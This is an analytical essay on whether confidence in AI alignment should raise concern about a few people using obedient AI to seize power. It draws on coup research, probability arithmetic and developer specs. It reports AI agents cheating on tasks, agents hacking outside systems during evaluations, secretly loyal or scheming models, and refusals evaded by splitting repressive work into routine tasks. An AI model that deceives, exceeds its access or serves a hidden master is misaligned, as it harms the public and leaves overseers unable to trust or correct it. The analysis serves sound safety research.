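# Does optimism about AI alignment commit people to worrying about concentrated power?

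## Two ways advanced AI could end with a few in control

Advanced AI could leave most people with no say over their future in at least two ways. The better-known one is AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers never intended and end up in control of humanity. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours introduces this danger with a 2023 statement. In it, hundreds of prominent AI scientists and other public figures said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

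The second way is power concentration, in which a small group of people uses AI systems that follow their orders to gain lasting control over a country or the world. Sometimes this happens through a power grab, a deliberate and illegitimate seizure of power such as a coup. It can also happen slowly, as the group accumulates wealth and others come to depend on it, so that no one can say exactly when it took control.

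AI that reliably does what its controllers want is the main protection against the first of these dangers, but it is also more or less what a would-be dictator needs for the second.

### One order, three kinds of AI system

An AI system is aligned when it tries to do what it is supposed to do. This definition leaves open who decides what that is, and people often mean different things by "aligned".

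A president who expects to lose an election could order an AI system that runs the country's electoral office to cancel the vote by taking down the list of polling stations, sending every voter a notice of postponement, and drafting a legal justification. A system with operator alignment, meaning alignment to the wishes of whoever controls it, would carry out the order competently, while one with value alignment, meaning alignment to moral values or to the law, would refuse.

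A misaligned system, one with aims its developers did not intend, is harder to predict. It might cancel the election because turmoil serves its aims, or refuse to for reasons unrelated to democracy. In either case, an onlooker could easily mistake it for one of the other two systems. This is a large part of why misalignment is hard to rule out.

Researchers who speak of "solving alignment" usually mean operator alignment. In episode *46* (2025) of AXRP, his podcast on AI safety research, Daniel Filan described the problem as getting an AI to do what a person wants. Operator alignment alone would not stop the president. Developers might also train their systems to refuse illegal orders, but whether they could and would is a separate dispute.

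### Why rulers have needed other people

In an office staffed by humans, the same order has to pass through many people, and any of them may refuse to carry it out. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from Forethought, calls this reluctance a crucial check on power throughout history. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups. Whistleblowers make it harder for companies to get away with misconduct. Even autocrats have to keep the army on their side. One of the report's examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The third official in line carried out the order, so the check can fail. But the refusals turned the dismissal into a national scandal, and Nixon was out of office within a year.

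Even military coups, which seem to rely on force alone, depend on cooperation, Tom Davidson, the report's lead author, told AXRP, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Hardly any soldier wants to fight his own countrymen, so most want to be on whichever side is going to win, and the plotter's task is to persuade them that he has already won. That is why plotters capture radio stations, and why a plotter may gather the generals, announce that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and count on nobody objecting. A tenth of an army can take power this way if the other soldiers each believe that the rest have joined the coup. But a bluff like this can't make it possible to run a country that will not cooperate. Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that met such wide discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

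If machines that obey the president replaced the soldiers, civil servants and factory workers, the president would have nobody left to persuade and no strikes to fear. The replacement would not have to be complete. Davidson thinks it would be enough for a tenth of the military's AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotter, if the other nine tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He is also not confident that the text of the American constitution, which was written before robots existed, would forbid a robot army that obeys only the president, although he thinks such an army would plainly go against its intention.

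The claim is only that rulers have always had to keep enough people willing to carry out their orders, and that this has limited what rulers could do. That is consistent with plenty of people having carried out monstrous orders.

### Three mechanisms

Davidson and colleagues, writing in April 2025, have in mind AI far more capable than any that existed then. It would surpass the best human experts in fields including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They use an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run about 10²³ computing operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run the equivalent of between one million and ten billion human workers. That range is too wide to be much of an estimate, but even the low end is a million workers who can work around the clock.

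Their first mechanism is an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader. They do not expect this by default, because courts, journalists and legislators would press for systems that follow the law, but they worry that this pressure would fail. In one of their scenarios, the army is rushing to buy robots as tension with a rival power rises, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. Leaders have everyday reasons to like obedient staff, and it is hard to specify in advance what an AI system should do when, for example, a court and a president disagree about what is legal.

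AI systems can also be secretly loyal to one person. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of the research staff with AI systems that answer to him. He tells them to build the next generation so that it secretly serves his interests while appearing to serve its users. That generation builds the next in the same way, until the company is selling secretly loyal systems to the armed forces. According to the paper, this would have been very difficult to do unnoticed in 2025, because it took a great deal of technical work and the deception that researchers could train into a model was basic and easy to discover. Whether it stays difficult depends on whether methods of hiding loyalty improve faster than methods of detecting it, and the paper does not claim to know which will. Its concern is that the company with the best AI would also be better equipped than its auditors.

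The last mechanism, exclusive access, works even if no army or ministry ever installs an AI system. Developers already hold new models back for months before release, and they will probably never release the most dangerous abilities to the public. Staff may lose access too once AI systems do their research, but a chief executive or senior official could still demand unrestricted use. The danger comes from unequal access, since people could keep one another in check if everybody had these abilities. One person with a superhuman weapons laboratory and hacking team, in a society that has neither, could build a private force or take over the military's machines.

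The three reinforce one another. Openly loyal AI researchers inside a company are the obvious tool for planting hidden loyalties in its products. A president with exclusive access to a brilliant political adviser could ask it how to get loyal robots past the legislature.

### The parallel with AI takeover

When the report came out, Davidson compared AI takeover with an AI-enabled coup. In both scenarios, humanity develops superhuman AI, which then seizes power. The only real difference is whether the AI is misaligned and seeks power, in which case it seizes power for itself, or is controlled by a small group, in which case it seizes power for the group.

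A hidden loyalty is very close to what alignment researchers call scheming, in which an AI system conceals its real aims from the people who test it. The difference is that someone puts a hidden loyalty there deliberately, while scheming emerges from training without anyone wanting it. Because both involve concealed aims, an audit for one has a fair chance of finding the other.

The parallel is incomplete, though, because a coup needs a person willing to attempt it. Davidson and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how many such people there are, but Davidson told AXRP that very many people want more power and that, by default, some of them will have a great deal of control over AI. This is also why he ranks coups above terrorist attacks with AI-designed germs, since few people want everyone dead and nearly all powerful people want to stop those who do.

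Davidson considers coups and AI takeover comparable in importance. When Filan pressed him, he ranked coups "maybe second behind AI takeover", but ahead of it for anyone deciding what to work on next, because so few people work on coups. This is one informed researcher's ranking, and it isn't based on a calculation.

Filan also pointed out that if a coup relies on AI that is loyal to the president, alignment is the technology that makes the coup possible. Davidson only partly agreed. He said a president who knew that his AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it an army, but one who wrongly believed it was aligned would go ahead. The coup might well succeed, and the AI would later push him aside. On this view, coups are a danger whether or not anyone solves alignment, but solving it changes who holds power at the end. Davidson did concede that solving alignment raises the risk if everybody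 would otherwise know it was unsolved, because it removes a reason for plotters to hold back.

### Slower routes

Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, shares his worry about coups but gives more weight than he does to ways a few people could gain control without one. She described two of them to 80,000 Hours.

One way is through wealth. Nearly everybody can now withhold their labour, and a government cannot simply confiscate it. Hadshar expects AI eventually to do most or all paid work. Wages would then collapse, the returns would go to whoever owns the machines, and governments would depend on the AI industry for revenue instead of on taxpayers. Oil states are a rough precedent, and several of them treat their populations badly. Norway stayed democratic, though, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil money came. But Hadshar points out that oil supplies only around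 30% of Norway's revenue, by her rough figures, against about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If the share is what matters, an economy that runs almost wholly on AI looks worse than any of them. She does expect governments to redistribute some of the wealth, but objects that people who live on handouts have no leverage over whoever provides them.

A government that cancels an election today risks strikes, revolt and a wrecked economy. Hadshar asks what it would have to lose once machines do the work and staff the army. She thinks it more likely, though, that elections will continue but stop mattering than that they will be cancelled. In this scenario, political parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies, the candidates compete over who offers the nicest benefits, and a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment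 out of public view.

The other route is that people become less able to understand what is going on. Events may move too fast to follow, the powerful may have much better AI for making sense of them than everyone else has, and some of the powerful may sow confusion on purpose. Hadshar grants that AI could also improve people's understanding by making fact-checking easier, and she claims only that the problem could get much worse, not that it will. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, repeatedly asked why people wouldn't stop extreme concentration of power, since almost nobody wants it, including most of today's rich and powerful. Hadshar answers that people can only stop what they notice in time. This is a plausible account of how such concentration could happen but weak evidence that it will, and the whole slower scenario depends on AI becoming able to do nearly everything.

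### Where alignment stands in December 2026

The best models now do what their users ask most of the time, and the exceptions range from petty to serious. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security start-up Gray Swan, includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The worst of the twenty models, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 62.8%, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a much worse case, in which a group of OpenAI agents under evaluation hacked another company over several days in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models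 gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and a search through some 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", where the company used to say "very low". The wide spread in cheating rates suggests that developers' choices matter, which is encouraging, but the break-ins involved models from the two companies that now do best on that test.

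Alignment optimists think misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because alignment is achievable, so they can see this record as a set of faults that engineers will fix. Alignment pessimists think advanced AI will probably be misaligned unless development changes greatly, and they see the record as a warning. If the optimists are right, an AI takeover is unlikely, but a president who wants to cancel an election would have an AI system that would do it for him. Should people who think alignment is easy therefore worry most about a few people using AI to take control?

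## The argument from easy alignment to concentrated power

The argument that they should has four premises:

1. AI becomes capable enough to decide who rules (C).
2. It does what its controllers want (A).
3. Few people control it.
4. They use it to take or entrench power, and they succeed.

The case for fearing an AI takeover also starts from the premise that AI will become very capable, but it assumes that people will fail to control it. An argument that alignment is easy therefore gives no reason to think very capable AI is less likely, but it does give a reason to think somebody will control it. *The Alignment Trap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks safety researchers who will end up controlling AI if their work makes it easier to control. One commenter replied that a likely answer was "an AI", which is the view of those who fear a takeover.

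### The arithmetic

Four numbers turn the argument into a comparison. P(C) is the chance that AI becomes capable enough to decide who rules. If it does, a is the chance that it does what its controllers want. If it is both capable and aligned in this sense, k is the chance that few people control it and successfully use it to take or entrench power. If it is capable and misaligned, t is the chance that it takes over. Then:

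Takeover risk = P(C) × (1 − a) × t

Concentration risk = P(C) × a × k

Suppose a pessimist and an optimist disagree only about how likely AI is to be aligned. Both are certain that very capable AI is coming, so P(C) is 1. Both give misaligned AI a 50% chance of taking over (t = 0.5) and aligned AI a 10% chance of leading to concentrated power (k = 0.1). The pessimist gives alignment a 20% chance, so he puts the risk of takeover at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the risk of concentration at 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. The optimist gives alignment a 98% chance, so she puts the risk of takeover at 1% and the risk of concentration at 9.8%.

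These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. They show how the optimist can be much less worried than the pessimist overall (10.8% against 42%) and still have more reason to fear a dictator.

Concentration is the likelier of the two whenever ak is greater than (1 − a)t. Dividing both sides by a gives the condition:

k > t(1 − a)/a

Throughout the table, t is 0.5 and k is 10%. The last column gives the value k would have to exceed for concentration to rank first.

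| Chance of alignment (a) | Takeover risk | Concentration risk | k needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 2% | impossible |
| 50% | 25% | 5% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 8% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 9% | 5.6% |
| 98% | 1% | 9.8% | 1.0% |

A pessimist who is 20% confident in alignment must rank takeover first whatever he thinks of presidents and chief executives, because concentrated power would match it only if k, the chance that obedient and enormously capable AI leaves a few people in lasting control, were 200%. If k is 10%, concentrated power becomes the larger risk once confidence in alignment passes about 83%. For an optimist who is 98% confident, a k of just over 1% is enough, and she would need a k of only about 2% even if misaligned AI were certain to take over. To keep takeover first, she has to be at least 98% sure that aligned AI will not leave a few people in lasting control, which is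 a lot of confidence to have about politics.

This argument compares how likely takeover and human tyranny are, not how bad they would be. Someone who thinks takeover would be ten times as bad would set k at about 10% instead of 1%.

P(C) appears in both formulas and cancels out of the comparison. If the optimist gives AI only a 10% chance of becoming so capable, her two risks shrink to 0.1% and 0.98%. Both may now rank below nuclear war, but their order hasn't changed. A sceptic about AI's capabilities can therefore dismiss both dangers on those grounds, but not just one.

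The formulas assume that both dangers need equally capable AI, but a coup may need less. Tom Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a president with a loyal robot army would not need a brilliant AI strategist, because the strategy is obvious. If he is right, a coup could become possible before an AI takeover does, and doubts about the most advanced AI would count more heavily against a takeover than against a coup.

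### What k has to cover

Most of the difficulty lies in k, which is the product of two probabilities. If there is a 50% chance that few people control the AI, and a 20% chance that they then use it to take power and succeed, k is 10%.

Davidson thinks that just one, two or three companies may control the most powerful AI systems. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes how this might happen. He starts from the possibility that advanced AI will keep needing a great deal of capital and proprietary knowledge. In his scenario, governments that are desperate for growth and afraid of falling behind their rivals give AI companies a legal regime of their own. The companies then absorb much of the rest of the economy, including energy and logistics, and merge into the security state. Carvalho notes that this route depends on how hard it is for competitors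 to catch up with the leaders. He calls the whole scenario a tail risk, but for someone who is 98% sure of alignment, a tail risk of 2% would be enough to put it first among their concerns.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. A story that ends in permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Arms manufacturers are a useful test. Daniel Filan asked Davidson on AXRP whether any had ever used its own weapons to stage a coup. Davidson knew of none, and the nearest precedent he could offer was the American fruit company that arranged a military coup in a poor country. He described two obstacles to a coup by an arms maker. Its weapons need soldiers, whom armies train to respect the rule of law, and an army has many suppliers, who would all have to collude.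 Davidson thinks AI could remove both obstacles, since autonomous weapons need no soldiers and one company's AI might design all of them.

Davidson also mentioned an obstacle that might remain. A company might find it impossible to keep secret control of all the AI systems in a real army, because there would be hundreds of different ones, and contractors and counter-intelligence staff would be looking for tampering. A head of state has less to hide, because he can openly claim that the army's AI systems should obey him. Davidson considers China and Russia especially exposed, since their leaders have already concentrated much of the power in their own hands. So k differs between would-be rulers, and an argument that a company coup is unlikely may give no reason to lower the estimate for a presidential one.

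Davidson has estimated something close to k. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast interview, he guessed that the United States has about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next thirty years. He put the risk without AI at around 2%. The 10% resembles the k in the example only by coincidence. It covers only one country, leaves out the slower routes to concentrated power, and isn't conditional on very capable, aligned AI. Adding that condition would raise it. If such AI has an even chance of arriving within the thirty years, and the eight points that AI adds all depend on it, k would be about 16% for the United States alone. Davidson was only guessing, but an optimist who is 98% sure of alignment and still ranks AI takeover first would have to think 16% too high by roughly a factor of ten.

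The risk also depends on the period considered. A 10% risk of a coup over thirty years becomes about 30% over a century if it stays constant, and every new president or chief executive brings a new chance of one. The risk of AI takeover, by contrast, could fall to almost nothing once engineers know how to align AI and do it. The risk of a coup could also fall if countries learn to guard against it. But an optimist who sets k very low is making a claim about everyone who will ever control the technology, including future leaders we can't yet identify.

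### AI that only seems aligned

Treating A as all-or-nothing is a simplification that counts each possible future towards only one danger. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the arguments people give about AI risk, finds a dispute on this point. Many of the speakers it covers worry about what humans will do with AI, but they disagree about whether human misuse replaces the danger from autonomous AI or adds to it. Eight of them argued that the danger is human misuse and not autonomous AI at all.

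The formulas are based on displacement, which is sometimes wrong. In Davidson's example, a president's seemingly aligned AI later pushes him aside. The formulas would count this only as an AI takeover, even though a few people seized power first. They therefore understate the risk of concentrated power, especially for pessimists, who think AI that only seems aligned is common.

The formulas also let a and k vary independently, but fear of misalignment may help keep k down. Filan raised this possibility on AXRP as a reason for hope. A company that gives its AI a hidden loyalty has learned that AI can hide its loyalties, so it should wonder whether the AI has a hidden loyalty of its own. Suppose the head of the company is 95% sure that it doesn't. By that estimate, staging a coup carries a 5% chance of handing the world to the AI. People who run AI companies already live comfortably, so they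 may not think the risk is worth taking.

Davidson wasn't convinced. He said that a company that had accepted that level of risk when it released the AI would have no new reason to panic, and that its own tests might reassure it. But he granted that plotters would probably have to deploy their AI in the army faster than their competitors did, and that real worry about misalignment would make them hesitate. If so, k should be higher in a world where alignment has succeeded and everybody knows it. An optimist therefore can't adopt a pessimist's low k if it is low because the plotters are too afraid of their own AI to use it.

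### The alignment dilemma

So far the argument has been about what to expect. A further claim is that work on alignment itself adds to the danger. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this claim as the "AGI alignment dilemma". The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that pursues goals and does virtually all intellectual work much better than humans. If its goals are not the ones its designers intended, AGI may well disempower humanity, because power and resources help with almost any goal. If it is aligned, the people who control it could use it to disempower humanity for their own reasons. Both outcomes are catastrophic, so developers seem to risk catastrophe whether or not they succeed at alignment.

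The half about aligned AI builds on work by the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argued in 2023 that completely aligned AGI is by definition AGI that does what its operators want, whether good or bad. Operators with a monopoly or near-monopoly on it would have far more power than any present technology gives anyone. Friederich also expected that even if the operators were kind at first, their intentions would eventually change for the worse or less kind people would replace them.

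Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept the worry but deny that it follows from the definition, because the danger depends on whom the AI is aligned with. An AI that serves one group may harm everyone outside it, but this risk disappears if the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned well enough not to seize power but still be too unreliable to complete a dictator's plans. An AI could also pose both dangers if it were obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order but not obedient enough to rule out a takeover.

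They also distinguish static alignment, in which the AI's goals match its controllers' present goals, from dynamic alignment, in which the AI's goals change as its controllers' goals do. People plotting to take over a country would change their minds many times during a long campaign, so dynamic alignment is much more useful to them. Static alignment is safer in that respect, but it can turn into misalignment as the controllers' goals change.

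Misalignment does not guarantee catastrophe either. They consider the objection that AGI might act on a bundle of learned habits instead of single-mindedly maximising anything. They reply that planning is so useful that AGI will probably be able to plan, and will then notice that power is useful too. But they allow that an AI with limited goals, such as finishing a task by tonight, might have less reason to seek extreme power than one with open-ended goals. So t could be well below 1.

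For these reasons they call it a tradeoff rather than a strict dilemma. Other things being equal, more alignment lowers the risk of takeover and raises the risk of misuse. How much it raises the risk of misuse is an empirical question, and the answer will vary by technique.

They answer that many current techniques plausibly do raise the risk of misuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI, a variant that Anthropic developed, has a model make the comparisons. Representation engineering directly changes a model's internal activity, for example to make it more or less honest. These methods make AI predictable and useful, and without them it would be very hard to use AI to carry out any elaborate plan, good or bad. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged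 in 2022 that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

One objection is that developers use the same methods to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that users keep finding ways around the refusals and that a little further training can remove them. The developers can do that training whenever they like, or whenever a government makes them, so refusals that stop customers don't constrain the company itself.

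This is a good argument for the direction of the effect, but it doesn't establish the size. The paper reasons from how the techniques work and describes the matter as necessarily speculative. It also uses "misuse" to cover more than power concentration. Several of its examples involve users who want help with poisons or germs, which are of little use for estimating k. The relevant part is the discussion of designers and the people who might coerce them.

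Some safety work seems to avoid the tradeoff. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest research on robustness, which keeps an AI's behaviour stable when it is given strange or hostile inputs. They are also hopeful that social measures would lower both risks, including outside risk assessments before release and anything that slows a race between developers. A race would also affect whom the AI serves. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. States that care less about power would lose influence to those that care more, and the result could be catastrophic even with aligned AI. So it may be possible to align AI with everyone's interests, but the people paying for it will probably want it to serve their own.

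This argument doesn't make alignment a mistake. Raising a by ten percentage points lowers the takeover risk by 10t points and raises the concentration risk by 10k points. In the worked example, the takeover risk falls by five points and the concentration risk rises by one. The total risk falls as long as k is smaller than t, meaning that obedient AI is less likely to produce lasting rule by a few than misaligned AI is to take over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves say that alignment techniques could be worth using even if they always increased misuse.

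### A larger risk is not always the better one to work on

The arithmetic ranks dangers by size, but the choice of what to work on also depends on how much difference another person could make. Davidson can therefore rank AI takeover as the largest danger and still want the next researcher to work on coups.

An optimist about alignment can still have reason to work on it. The optimist in the example puts the risk of takeover at 1% and the risk of concentrated power at 9.8%. Suppose a year of her work on alignment would remove a hundredth of the takeover risk, while a year of her work on political safeguards would remove a thousandth of the concentration risk. Either year would then reduce the total risk by about 0.01 percentage points. If she is much better at engineering than at lobbying, she should keep working on alignment. She may also be optimistic because she expects engineers like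 her to keep working on it, in which case it would be odd for her to cite her optimism as a reason to stop.

Still, people's priorities should respond to a change in the size of a risk. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a forum post, describes a safety researcher who was pretty sure that alignment would be solved by default. His colleagues kept telling him that he couldn't be more than 99% sure, and that he should keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%. The post grants that 1% of something huge is still huge, but argues that people should notice when their top priority has become "arguably 100x less important" and look at problems that would remain after alignment is solved, such as how society should use such powerful systems responsibly. When a commenter pointed out that few informed people share the researcher's optimism, the reply was that some effort should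 still go towards the case where alignment is easy, even if that case is less likely than not. That seems right. The remaining 1% gave the researcher a reason to keep working on alignment, but not to ignore other problems.

### What would count as inconsistent

People who accuse alignment optimists of inconsistency for not worrying about concentrated power could be making any of three complaints, only two of which are about logic.

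**Incompatible probabilities.** Suppose someone says that alignment has a 98% chance of success, that misaligned AI would take over half the time, that k is 5%, and that takeover is more likely than concentrated power. These claims can't all be true, because the first three make takeover 1% likely and concentrated power 4.9% likely. The arithmetic doesn't show which claim to reject. This mistake is rare in print because hardly anybody publishes all the numbers.

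A person might rely on a premise in one argument and reject it in another. For example, they might dismiss AI takeover because AI is a tool that does whatever its owner says, then dismiss coups because AI would refuse to take part in one. Or they might say that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world, so winning the race is essential, but that no single company could dominate because rivals always catch up. These positions might be made consistent if AI would obey its owner in everything except crimes, or if companies catch up with one another more easily than countries do. But someone has to supply that explanation before the two arguments can be used together.

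Many people argue that alignment is achievable without mentioning coups. This is not inconsistent, because they haven't denied that coups are a risk. They may have been answering a different question, have no view on politics, or think k is too small to be worth a paragraph. But if someone publishes a ranking of AI's dangers and leaves coups out, the omission implies that they think k is low, and it is fair to ask why.

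A view can pass these tests and still be wrong. An estimate of one in a million for k is consistent with the arithmetic, but it may be wrong about people.

### Ways to accept easy alignment and reject the conclusion

An optimist who doesn't think concentrated power is the largest danger left has several consistent replies:

- AI will refuse: developers will align it with the law or with moral values, so it won't help anyone seize power.
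- Power will be in good hands: the few people in control won't want to abuse it.
- Competition or institutions will hold: many actors will have strong AI, or courts, voters and armies will stop anyone who tries.
- Capability will stay low: AI will never be able to decide who rules.

The reply about refusal changes the meaning of "alignment" in premise 2. The reply about low capability contradicts premise 1, and the other two contradict premise 3 or 4. Each reply needs its own evidence, because none follows from the claim that alignment is easy.

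Some optimists say that regulation is the real threat, because rules written in the name of safety would hand control of AI to governments and a few favoured companies. These optimists already think that a few people could use AI to gain lasting control, and disagree only about who those people would be and how they would gain it.

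## Whether aligned AI would refuse to help seize power

An optimist's natural first reply is that aligned AI would refuse to help seize power. If engineers can make AI do what they intend, they can make it decent, and decent AI would refuse to cancel an election for a president, just as a decent civil servant would. The argument about concentrated power depends on operator alignment. If AI has value alignment instead, a would-be dictator again needs cooperation he may not get.

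Being confident about alignment means being confident that engineers can give a machine the aims they choose, but it doesn't imply any view about which aims they will choose.

### The same technique can instil either

A common way to give a model values is to write them down and train the model on text that illustrates them. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) show by experiment how much the document's content matters. They had an Anthropic model generate about 18,000 advice transcripts and stories from Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models. They generated a second set of similar size from a handbook on careful work that contained nothing about values. The procedures were otherwise almost identical. They then used each set to train small add-ons for other companies' models.

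The add-ons based on Anthropic's principles made the models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help. The add-ons based on the handbook made the models worse at resisting them, even though the handbook is only about careful work, and also made them refuse fewer harmless requests. Whoever runs the model can turn an add-on's strength up or down at any time. The models were small, and nobody tried to train loyalty to a person, so this is only indirect evidence about whether an AI would help a dictator.

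Good values and obedience may not be equally easy to instil. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* relays reports from alignment researchers that training a good character has helped models behave well in situations the training didn't cover. Even an obedient assistant needs some ethics, because manipulating its owner into wanting something else would hardly count as obeying him. A developer who trained for obedience alone might therefore get a less reliable product. That would support the optimist's case, but the evidence so far is hearsay. It also gives a developer no reason to add scruples that would obstruct his own plans.

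### What the developers have written down

In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants its models to have, Anthropic tells Claude not to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. It compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the passage and observes that Anthropic encourages such refusals rather than merely allowing them. The part about Anthropic matters most here, because the people who run an AI company are among the few who could use its models to take power.

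OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness "the foundation", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment where their instructions run out, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight", so faithfulness does not mean taking orders literally.

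This is not pure operator alignment either. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from October 2025, ruled out using the models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic processes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Spec with the one it replaced and found the red lines unchanged. A president who asked an OpenAI model to keep voters from the polls should therefore get a refusal.

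The companies differ more over how far a model should trust its own judgment. Anthropic emphasises character, while OpenAI relies on rules, and Mowshowitz thinks the gap has widened. Under OpenAI's new Spec, a model should not decide for itself what people truly want or how society should develop, and it must support attempts to correct it or shut it down. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI does not want a few people to control AI. But OpenAI's red line on civic participation is a promise about what the company will allow, whereas Anthropic also tells its model to refuse to help Anthropic seize power.

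Refusal may not be enough to stop a coup. Tom Davidson describes a plotter who needs only a tenth of the army's AI systems to be loyal to him, provided the others do nothing. The 2025 Spec told models to default to inaction when two of their most basic rules conflict, which is sensible for an office assistant but could help such a plotter.

### What models refuse in practice

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 requests drawn from the methods of past authoritarians. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, such as one to build a system that identifies protest organisers by their faces. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

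Hall then partly hid the purpose by asking the models to make routine changes to software that was plainly built for repression. All five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without asking what it was for. Claude Opus 4.6 once refused to improve code for targeting dissidents, but such refusals were rare.

Other AI models did the scoring, and newer models may do better. The test also covers only what an ordinary customer can get from a model, so, as Hall acknowledges, it can't show what the head of an AI company could do by changing the model. Even so, the results count against the idea that a model with good written principles will notice when it is working for a dictator, and a competent coup planner would divide the work into routine technical tasks.

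### AI loyal to the law

Telling AI to be good invites a dispute about whose idea of goodness it should have. The law is a less partisan standard, and Davidson wants AI systems, especially military ones, to be loyal to it instead of to any individual. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) sets out a broader proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents reject illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The proposal builds on the law governing employees and others who act on someone's behalf. That law rests on the assumption that these people must obey the law themselves, which stops their employers from profiting by having them break it. Using AI agents without such a duty would remove that safeguard.

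In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan questioned Davidson about the drawbacks. The law is often unclear. Filan said, as what he called a silly example, that he is only 90% sure the United States Air Force is constitutional, because the constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force. Lawbreaking has also sometimes turned out well. The United States exists because part of the British state broke away illegally, and people in an authoritarian country may also need to break the law.

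Davidson conceded much of this. He had thought that a sensible reading of today's laws would leave enough room to change them, but he now accepted that such a reading might lock in too much. He asked what an automated army should do if California illegally declared independence with wide support in the rest of the country. Today a power struggle would decide the outcome. Once AI runs the army, the AI's training will determine what the army does, whether or not anyone has thought about the question.

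His tentative solution was for AI to predict how the Supreme Court would rule if the judges were acting in good faith. Without that condition, judges who had joined a coup could approve it. Davidson thinks AI could work with a standard as vague as "good faith", just as people do. But an AI that decides when a court has stopped acting in good faith is using the kind of judgment that loyalty to the law was supposed to make unnecessary.

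A patient president might be able to seize power without breaking the law, so an AI that follows the law might help with every step. Davidson's example of a coup from within government is Venezuela, where the leadership filled the courts and legislature with loyalists and changed the law to remove the checks on its power.

The rules an AI follows can also have loopholes. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a general tells the AI building a new AI regiment to make the regiment loyal only to him and capable of breaking the law. The AI follows the law itself, but nobody has forbidden it to build AI that doesn't, so it does as he asks. The new Model Spec warns against getting around prohibitions through delegation, but that safeguard only applies where a prohibition already exists.

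### Barak's case for oversight

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that relying on a model's character to prevent concentrated power is "doomed to fail". Barak, who was giving his own opinions, takes concentrated power seriously and shares the intention behind the part of Claude's constitution that addresses it.

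His most practical objection is that a model will rarely have enough information to recognise a power grab. A human official can go home, talk to the neighbours and read the news, but a model on a classified network has only what its operators give it.

Governments will also want models that refuse less. Armed forces need equipment that follows clear and predictable rules, and Barak says nobody wants a wartime system whose reliability depends on how it interprets Kant or Mill. Hall recounts that in early 2026, when Anthropic insisted on limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Davidson told AXRP that little would stop the executive from demanding AI without guardrails, and that the companies might be in a weak position to refuse.

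Barak does not want models to have the independence they would need to stop a coup. He thinks Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance were good for civil liberties, but he does not want an "AI Snowden" that decides for itself to publish secrets. He considers it deeply undemocratic for companies to build one.

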